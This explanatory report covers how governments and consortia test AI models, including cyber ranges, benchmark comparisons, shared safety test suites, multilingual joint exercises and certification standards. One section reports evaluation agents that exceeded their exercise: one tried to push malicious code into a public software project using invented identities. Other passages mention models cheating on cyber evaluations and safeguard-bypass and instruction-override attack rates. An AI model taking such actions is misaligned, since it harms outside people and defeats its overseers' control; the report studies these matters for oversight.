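In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack on its own over many steps. AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, vulnerable business networks once it had gained access to them, but added that its ranges differed from real networks in ways that made them easier targets.

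The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Building and securing it took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way through The Last Ones but not through Zero Energy, so a model that succeeded at Zero Energy would have found a route that AISI had not put there.

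AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed in every run. The medians are a better guide to what an attacker should expect than GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, which got more attention in headlines and took 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of about $50.

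A calculation like the rule of three gives a lower bound on the success rate after twelve successes in a row. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times out of 12 only about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. So with 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs, the bound is 76%. But all these runs attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so they are a sample of one as evidence about hardened networks in general.

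AISI also reported that the models did "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to cybersecurity requests.
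- The network had automated security controls, but no defenders were watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began much as an attacker would who already had a foothold inside.
- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models less to navigate, though it also gave them fewer ways in.

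The models also had no internet access, which made the task harder, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than they did here. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts.

The test shows that two OpenAI models can reliably compromise a small but well-secured network without being told how, if their safeguards are off, they start with a foothold inside the network, and nobody is defending it. Doing so costs a few hundred dollars in model usage. The test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, and because of the setup error it is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from inside and starting from outside separately in the next version of the range.

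AISI also did not test the product that the public can use. In the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Constantin dates the GPT-6.2 Astra runs to 10–13 November, before the model went on sale. OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so OpenAI could have acted on the findings well before customers could read them.

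AISI came close to giving formal assurance in one respect. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest tier in its policy on dangerous capabilities. One of its criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a high-level goal. AISI compared its results with that criterion and said they support the rating.

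AISI could not have confirmed a rating below the threshold in the same way, because failed attacks do not prove that a model lacks an ability. A government test can therefore give much stronger support to a developer's claim that a model has a dangerous ability than to a claim that it lacks one.

### CAISSI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

American testers could examine DeepSeek V4 Pro without an agreement because its Chinese developer publishes the weights. CAISSI, then called CAISI, ran the model on cloud servers in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May. It compared the model with American models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) in five fields. Six of the benchmarks show the pattern.

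| Benchmark | What it tests | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
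| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such scores, CAISSI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the student answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and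 GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI also fitted a trend line to the performance of leading American models over time and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only about two months old.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported the ones its model did well on. CAISI committed to a set before seeing the results, and included two, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions, that developers could not look up. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell furthest behind on those two and on the hacking puzzles. To rule out a mistake in its set-up, CAISI also checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

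CAISI's evaluation establishes that the gap widens on the harder and less public tests, but it does not establish why. DeepSeek may have trained its model on the public tests. Another possible explanation is that some tests were too easy to separate a good model from a better one, since every model in the comparison scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks.

The eight-month figure also depends on choices that others could reasonably make differently. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, so mathematics counted as much as hacking. For most agent tasks, it set a budget of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), using its own weighted count. AISI had allowed up to 100 million on its cyber ranges in April. It has found that raising such limits changes both models' measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. On cyber tasks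 alone, AISI found that two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The two estimates need not conflict, since AISI looked at one field and CAISI averaged over five. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, and its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models had a headline about "shortcomings and risks". CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, which gives some protection against bias, as does the similar finding from AISI, which belongs to a different government.

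CAISI's evaluation supports the conclusions that DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly behind the best American models in the spring of 2026 and that DeepSeek's comparison understated the gap. The model was also cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, its nearest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not safeguards. In an earlier, broader evaluation, CAISI warned that security weaknesses and censorship could put developers, consumers and national security at risk.

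A less capable model is not necessarily less dangerous, since a criminal may prefer a slightly weaker model that does what he asks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in September 2026 CAISSI assessed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In Fasano and colleagues' own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and they compared GLM-5.3 unfavourably with their own company's models. Still, their tests measured how easily the safeguards can be bypassed, which a capability ranking leaves out.

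### Why AISI does not certify

AISI said in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It now has two more years of experience and much harder tests, so its view may have changed.

AISI has not announced any change to the position in its 2024 post, and the only note it has added to the post concerns the institute's change of name. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI offers to help developers and others establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It also says that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Certifiers need standards to certify against, so this is a step towards certification. But the offer concerns how companies should develop AI, and offering to help write standards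 does not mean that AISI is ready to vouch for anyone who meets them.

AISI's findings since 2024 give it reasons for caution. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Thesis9 notes that the institute has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts of progress this year, and that it expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did. The setup error in that test gave the models a head start. If a certifier's error instead made an attack harder, it might certify a model that it should have failed.

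Institutes also lack agreed criteria. AISI wanted governments and companies to define capability thresholds and to fix in advance which tests and results would show that a model had crossed each one. Without such thresholds, an institute can report that a model succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, but it has no common standard for passing or failing the model. The "Critical" rating is OpenAI's own, and another developer may set its threshold elsewhere.

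### Voluntary access and legal powers

AISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so the developer could refuse access or offer a restricted version a few days before launch. Companies have reasons to cooperate, because they get free expert testing and an institute's confirmation makes their claims more believable. These reasons are weakest for a company that expects bad results.

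American access is also voluntary, although the government has tried to give it more structure. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a 30-day testing window and classified benchmarks. By AISI's timings, 30 days would be enough for the light and standard tiers in sequence but would leave little time for the deepest work. Developers cannot train on classified benchmarks, which can also include knowledge that would help an attacker. However, outsiders cannot check whether the questions are sensible or the pass mark is fair. The framework for applying the order is unpublished, and that secrecy is disputed. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell what a completed test under the order would establish.

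CAISI also has indirect influence through federal purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies are considering buying. A company would find it harder to refuse a test that a large customer wants than to decline to take part in a research exercise.

The European Union has the most extensive legal powers to test AI models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, which are broadly capable models such as large language models. The Office may do this to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the documents the provider has supplied are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the Union as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model through a programming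 interface or other technical means, including source code.

From August 2026, a provider that withholds access risks a fine under the Act of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, while AISI has no comparable powers to fine or compel providers.

These are powers to investigate, however, and the Act does not require the Office to test every model before release. Britain's AISI may see a given model before the Office does, even though it has no power to compel providers to cooperate. An evaluation for compliance comes closer to formal assurance than AISI's reports do, because the Office has to compare evidence with legal requirements. But a provider that completes an evaluation without a penalty receives no certificate, and others should not treat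 that outcome as one.

The Office can legally demand access to a model, but its testers will also need the skill to draw out the model's abilities. AISI's experience suggests that this goes better when the developer's engineers are willing to explain how the model works.

### What a state tester adds, and what access costs

A state tester can know things that a private laboratory cannot. To design a realistic test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps attackers find difficult, and much of that information is secret. AISI regards this access as a distinctive strength of state-backed evaluators. It is part of a government department and developers do not pay it, so it has no commercial reason to please them. But because testing is voluntary, it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers so that it can test their next models.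 It can therefore hardly avoid having both of the roles it claims, as an independent check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" to them.

The access an institute needs for informative tests also makes it a target, because it may hold a version of a model that does not refuse requests, methods for defeating safeguards, and detailed accounts of how an attack could work. AISI noted in 2024 that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received. It limits each exercise to a named list of staff, uses code names for companies and tests, and hires specialists to look for weaknesses in its security. Even so, in April 2026 it reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

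Three months later, AISI was running a routine comparison of two cyber ranges when agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

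The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July through general security monitoring, since it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery and found no resulting harm.

The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine of the ten affected runs. Mythos 5 made 43 runs in total, which means about one in five was affected. This rate does not generalise, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some later agents picked up accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its limits. AISI does not know how likely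 such behaviour is elsewhere, or exactly when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

None of the models broke out of the test environment. AISI itself had given them internet access, because attackers have it and AISI wanted to know what the models could do under the same conditions. It had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

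The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also tested models in simulations based on the episode, published on 28 September, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

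AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November without internet access. This protected outsiders from the model, but it also denied the model tools and information that any real attacker could have found online.

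## Common test suites and shared testing services

Government institutes concentrate on a few frontier models, so a bank that wants to buy a customer-service agent has to look elsewhere for evidence. Suppose 20 banks are considering the same ten agents. If every bank hires a laboratory to test every agent, the laboratories will run 200 tests with different questions, and nobody will be able to compare the leak rates. A common test would take only ten runs and show every bank which agent leaked least. A regulator in another country could use the same results.

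This works only if the banks want to know roughly the same thing. A bank that lets its agent move money will learn little from a test of agents that can only talk. Organisers of shared testing therefore have to decide what to share, and their choices differ widely.

| Scheme | What participants share | What a user receives |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify tool kit (Singapore) | Software and a list of checks | A report that a company produces on its own system |
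| Global AI Assurance Pilot and Sandbox (Singapore) | Introductions to testers, and published lessons | An outside tester's results for one application, and a public case study |
| AILuminate (international) | Prompts, an automatic grader and a grading scale | One of five grades, overall and for each type of hazard |
| Testing and Experimentation Facilities (EU) | Test sites, equipment and specialist staff | Results from a trial in a realistic setting |
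| Basic safety requirements (China) | A list of risks, test methods and pass marks | A score that the provider can compare with the pass mark |

### Singapore's tool kit and its paired testers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify, a testing tool kit, for an international pilot in May 2022. More than 50 companies took an interest, including Dell, Hitachi and IBM, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. A company runs the tool kit on its own system, so it doesn't have to show its data or code to outsiders. The resulting report is first-party evidence. A buyer can see which checks the company ran, but the tool kit sets no pass mark, so the buyer has to decide whether the results are good enough.

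IMDA later set up a non-profit foundation to develop the tools, and in February 2025 the two bodies started bringing in outside testers. AI Verify Foundation (2025) describes the resulting Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, an anti-money-laundering assistant and a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthy clients. The testers had to examine the whole application and not just the language model inside it.

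Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work by both sides over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The partners spent so long deciding what to test that they had limited time to run the tests. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. In 13 of the 17 tests, participants had trouble finding or generating suitable data. Only five used standard benchmarks, mostly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark covers a company's internal documents.

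In a guest article in the foundation's report, the co-founder of one testing firm writes that about 10,000 prompts are needed for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The calculation behind the rule of three gives about 92,000, far more than the few hundred that most of the testers ran.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. As a result, the pilot produced evidence about how to test applications, but not about how well these 17 worked. A vendor that advertises its participation deserves credit for letting an outsider test its product, but its participation doesn't show that the product did well. Participants also asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same outcome on the same system, so they evidently could not yet count on testers to agree.

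The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and has no fixed end date. AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers. Each pair agrees commercial terms, finishes the work within three months and submits a case study for publication. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that 30 applications from 14 sectors have been tested since February 2025. That total matches the pilot's 17 plus the 13 pairs in the latest cohort. A bank could find a case study of an agent like the one it wants and copy the test plan, but it would have to pay for its own test.

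### How MLCommons calculates a grade

AILuminate gives every chat system the same test. It is organised by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that also runs speed benchmarks for AI hardware. The test covers 12 categories of hazard and has 24,000 prompts in each language. Half are public, for practice, and half are hidden and used only in the official test. MLCommons uses a group of evaluator models, which it tuned for the purpose, to judge whether each response violates its safety standard.

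The grade depends mainly on a ratio, in which the number of violating responses from the system is divided by the number from a reference system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the reference models as among the safest accessible models it tested, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Suppose the reference system answers the 12,000 hidden prompts and violates the standard 240 times, a rate of 2%. Other systems would then receive these grades:

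| Violating responses | Share of 12,000 | Ratio to reference | Grade | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 6.7% | 3.33 | Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| 480 | 4.0% | 2.00 | Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| 300 | 2.5% | 1.25 | Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.42 | Very Good | Less than 0.5 times |
| 11 | 0.09% | 0.05 | Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses |

A system graded "Good" can therefore violate the standard almost 50% more often than the reference. The grade can also change when the system does not. If MLCommons adopted a better reference system with only 120 violations, the system with 300 violations would have a ratio of 2.5 and drop to "Fair". AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) points out that the grading is not an absolute measure of safety. It is more useful to a buyer choosing between products already on sale than to one deciding whether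 any of them is safe enough.

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, and the accuracy of the evaluator models matters most there. If they wrongly flagged one safe response in every thousand, a flawless system would collect about 12 false violations and could miss "Excellent". MLCommons warns of considerable variance in the results, partly from automatic grading and partly from the choice of prompts. Experts, not real users, wrote the prompts, and each conversation ends after one reply. The bank could infer from a "Very Good" grade that a chat system seldom gives harmful answers to direct requests, but not whether an agent connected to customer accounts will disclose a balance to an impostor on the fifth attempt.

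### Test sites in Europe and pass marks in China

The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities give developers shared use of equipment and test sites that few small companies could afford to build themselves. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have jointly funded four networks of these sites, for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities, with a combined budget of more than €220 million. For example, the maker of a weeding robot can book a field, and the developer of a diagnostic tool can try it in a hospital.

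The customer gets results for its own product under conditions close to real use, which neither AI Verify nor AILuminate offers. But two makers of weeding robots may ask for different trials in different soil, so a farmer could not compare the results. The facilities can help a company prepare for European conformity assessment, but a trial there does not certify the product.

China has a numerical pass mark for generative AI services. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024 to support the security assessment that some providers of public AI services must complete. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because it supports the government's filing and registration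 process.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's output to contain none of 31 listed types of risk. A provider must also reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or harmful material. The provider keeps a bank of test questions that can provoke risky answers, with at least 2,000 questions according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy. The standard also requires providers to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content, because a service could otherwise avoid risky answers by refusing every question.

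The 90% figure is not comparable with the 0.1% that earns an "Excellent" from MLCommons, because both depend on how provocative the questions are. A service could give 100 risky answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% mark, but that mark is not necessarily laxer. The same problem arises within China because the standard defines a question bank by its ability to provoke the particular model under test, so two providers can meet the same pass mark with different questions. A common threshold gives a regulator a simple rule, but it does not show which service is safer unless the questions are also the same.

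Reuse abroad is even harder. The Chinese list of risks includes incitement to subvert state power as well as discrimination and infringement of privacy, so a foreign buyer who saw only a total score could not tell how much of it concerned harms they care about.

### One model in several laboratories

For states to accept one another's test results, two competent laboratories testing the same model should get about the same answer. An international network of government institutes has examined whether they do in three joint exercises. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

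In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first got 89.9% while the American one got 96.4%. The teams exchanged code, read each other's transcripts and found that the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to extract its final answers. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

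A second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores were 73.3 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, while the others gave basic ones. No team made a mistake this time, so all three scores are correct, but they measure the model under slightly different conditions. A buyer who saw only one score would not know that the model could get a different one.

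The second exercise, which Singapore led in the months before February 2025, covered two models in ten languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people who knew each language checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. On average, results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones, but some individual tests showed much larger differences. In the Japanese institute's tests of attacks that try to override a model's instructions, 63.7% succeeded against one model in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

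Both models handled privacy questions less safely in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 and 14 percentage points. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to disagreements between graders. They ran the test only once in each language and used few graders, so small gaps deserve little weight.

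A translated prompt may not test the same thing as the original. One prompt asked for help infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had already expired, so the request was harmless.

The choice of grader also had a large effect. To save labour, the institutes had a third language model grade every response, then compared its verdicts with those of people. Of 400 Japanese responses from one model, people rejected 81 as unacceptable, while the automatic grader rejected only 41, all of them among the 81. The share of acceptable responses was therefore 80% by the human count and 90% by the automatic count. If the pass mark were 85%, the model would pass only with the automatic grader.

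Many of the judge's errors involved a model that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. One of the stranger errors came in a French test where a model had to protect the password "Delta012". The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge ruled that the model had kept the secret.

The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools as well as answering questions. One part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, gave each agent 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent acted safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. One judge model disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%, far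 more often than the judge of ordinary conversations had. An agent's record can run to many steps, and the agent may start on a harmful task before stopping to ask a question. People tended to count that as a failure, while the judges sometimes passed it.

In another part of the exercise, the British, EU and Australian teams varied the settings of hacking tests. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected one model's scores but hardly changed the other's. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the first model's average score on a set of puzzles called InterCode by 39%. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Seah and colleagues saw these older models repeat failed steps or give up, so a higher limit did little to help them. AISI has since found that higher limits raise the scores of newer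 models.

The choice of test had the biggest effect on the scores. One model solved about two-thirds of the InterCode puzzles but a tenth of those in Cybench, a harder set. The two models' scores differed by about 11 percentage points on InterCode and by two on Cybench. A buyer who compared one model's InterCode score with the other's Cybench score would learn almost nothing about the models.

Agreeing on methods can reduce this variation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces the network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose settings and scoring rules so that results are comparable. Shared software also helps. UK AISI's free testing tool kit, Inspect, has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says other government institutions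 have adopted Inspect.

Mistakes in shared test materials affect everyone who uses them. The instructions for one InterCode task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two laboratories using the task could get identical results that were both wrong.

### Why a common test decays

A common test becomes less informative the more people use it. The simplest cause is a leak. If some of the questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model can answer those from memory. Suppose it would honestly solve a share a of the questions and has memorised a share c. Its score will be about

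c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 70% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random 20% will score 76% on average, and no one can tell from the score alone that it is inflated.

Developers can also train towards a test without seeing its questions. A firm whose sales depend on a ranking will train its model on the kinds of task that count towards it, which makes the ranking a poorer guide to how the model performs on other tasks. Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. The Chinese standard comes close to encouraging this by suggesting that providers use their question bank to improve the model and then test it again. A provider that draws its final assessment from the same bank will get a score that is too high, even if it acted in good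 faith.

Another problem is saturation, when the best models all score near the maximum. The institutes knew that GSM8K was probably saturated when they chose it for their first exercise, but accepted this because they were studying the procedure. In a real comparison, a minor software choice could outweigh every remaining difference between good models. Singapore's set-up lowered the model's score by 6.3 percentage points, while the best of the three scores was only 3.6 points short of perfect.

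The usual defence against leaks is to hide the questions. In its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons explains that it publishes practice prompts for transparency and to help developers improve, and hides the others to discourage training to the test. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on similar hidden ones has probably learned the prompts themselves. MLCommons also lets companies use the AILuminate name in public claims about a system's results only if those results are official and published, so a vendor may not advertise a practice score under that name.

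Hiding test questions also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check whether the questions are fair, correctly translated or relevant, and mistakes like the wrong file name may go unnoticed for longer. The questions are also no longer secure once a tester has sent them to a developer's own servers, which is why AISI asks developers not to log them. In guidance for the network, Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding sensitive data sets and details of successful attacks.

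Organisers can limit the damage by rotating the questions. If they replace a quarter every year, a leaked question will be out of use within four years, and the remaining three-quarters allow a comparison with the year before. The new questions will differ in difficulty from the old ones, but item response theory, which CAISI used to combine benchmarks, can correct for this if enough questions overlap. Relative grades also help, because harder prompts should raise the violation counts of both the system and the reference. Rotation does little about saturation unless the new questions are harder, and somebody has to keep paying experts to write them.

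### A hospital's test of its own application

Even a fresh, secret test of a general model may miss what a particular user needs to know. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong benchmark results can still fail once a company connects it to specialised data, filters and other software. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, a 2025 paper, cautions that performance on a benchmark may not predict behaviour in other settings.

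Changi General Hospital in Singapore took part in the pilot with an application that summarises medical reports and recommends when each patient should return for a check-up. An AILuminate grade for the underlying model might show that it seldom gives harmful answers to the public, but the hospital needed to know whether the application copied the facts correctly and applied the medical guidelines to them.

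Its tester, Softserve, used the hospital's historical records, but staff first had to re-annotate some of them so that software could score the results. Softserve started by comparing the final summary and recommendation with a medical expert's version. It then added two checks inside the application. It compared the facts the model had extracted with the expert's list of facts, and it ran the extracted facts through a fixed decision tree based on the guidelines to see what recommendation they implied.

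The extra checks can expose errors that a test of the final output would miss. Suppose a report mentions three polyps, the model extracts two, and the guidelines recommend an earlier check-up for three. The summary might still score well for general quality because everything else in it is right, but the patient would return too late. AI Verify Foundation uses the number of polyps as an example of a single fact that can invalidate a whole summary. If the report had mentioned two polyps and the model had extracted one, the recommendation might have been correct by luck, and only the check on extracted facts would have revealed the error.

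The checks also help locate errors. If the extracted facts are right but the application's recommendation differs from the decision tree's, the developers should look at how the application applies the guidelines. If the facts are wrong, they should start with the extraction. Simple scripts made both comparisons, so the hospital did not have to rely on a second language model to check the first.

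This took more effort than looking up a grade, and another hospital could not simply adopt the result, because its doctors may write their reports differently. That hospital could reuse the two extra checks, and also the decision tree if it follows the same guidelines, but it would have to annotate its own records.

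## What standards specify and what a certificate attests

Changi General Hospital and its tester decided between themselves what counted as a correct summary. A certifier has to use requirements that are already written down, usually in a standard, and its certificate can attest only to those requirements. The bank's vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the vendor manages AI but not how often its agent leaks information, because the standard has no requirement about leaks.

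### Process, performance and method

A management-process standard describes how an organisation should run its work, including who is responsible for what and which records to keep. A product-performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve. A test-method standard describes how to measure something without setting a required result.

All of these apply to cars. A brake factory can hold a certificate for its quality management. United Nations Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, describes track tests and limits how fast a car may still be moving when it hits the target. The braking system may use a neural network to recognise the obstacle, but the inspector can check the impact speed without knowing how the network works.

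AI standards are most developed for management. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, and Europe added a quality-management standard in 2026. Test methods exist for some older uses of machine learning. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, covers measuring the performance of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. For language models and agents, most published methods are drafts, guidance or one organisation's benchmark. A report published by NIST lists terminology and testing methods among the areas where people have said standards are urgently needed.

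Performance standards are the rarest kind. China has set pass marks for generative AI services, but no international standard sets a maximum leak rate for a customer-service agent or limits how much a frontier model may help an attacker. One reason is that a performance limit has to fit the use, while the same management requirements can apply to a spam filter and a surgical robot. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that requirements and evaluation methods vary significantly between applications.

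### What makes a requirement certifiable

To certify against a requirement, an assessor needs a clear definition of what is being assessed, a property that can be measured, a repeatable way to measure it, and a rule for what result passes.

| Condition | "Has a documented risk process" | "Will not help build a weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The risk process of a named company or division | Unclear: the model alone, or the model with its filters, tools and later updates |
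| Criterion | The required documents exist and staff follow them | Unclear: a chemistry lesson is some help |
| Method | Read the documents, interview staff, sample the records | Attempted misuse and trials with volunteers, which depend on the testers' skill |
| Pass rule | Every required element is present, with no serious gap | "Never", which no number of tests can show |

Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a requirement of the first type. It obliges providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. An auditor can ask who holds each one and look for evidence that they do the work. Even so, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure because it needs the most clarification, and supplies a detailed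 checklist. Measure 8.3 asks providers to promote a healthy risk culture. Two auditors could interview the same staff and disagree about whether the provider had done so, and a checklist would only partly help them.

A requirement can be easy to certify and still achieve little. For example, a company might give risk oversight to a director who never opens the reports. An auditor will miss this if they only check the organisation chart, but may notice it if they sample the minutes of meetings.

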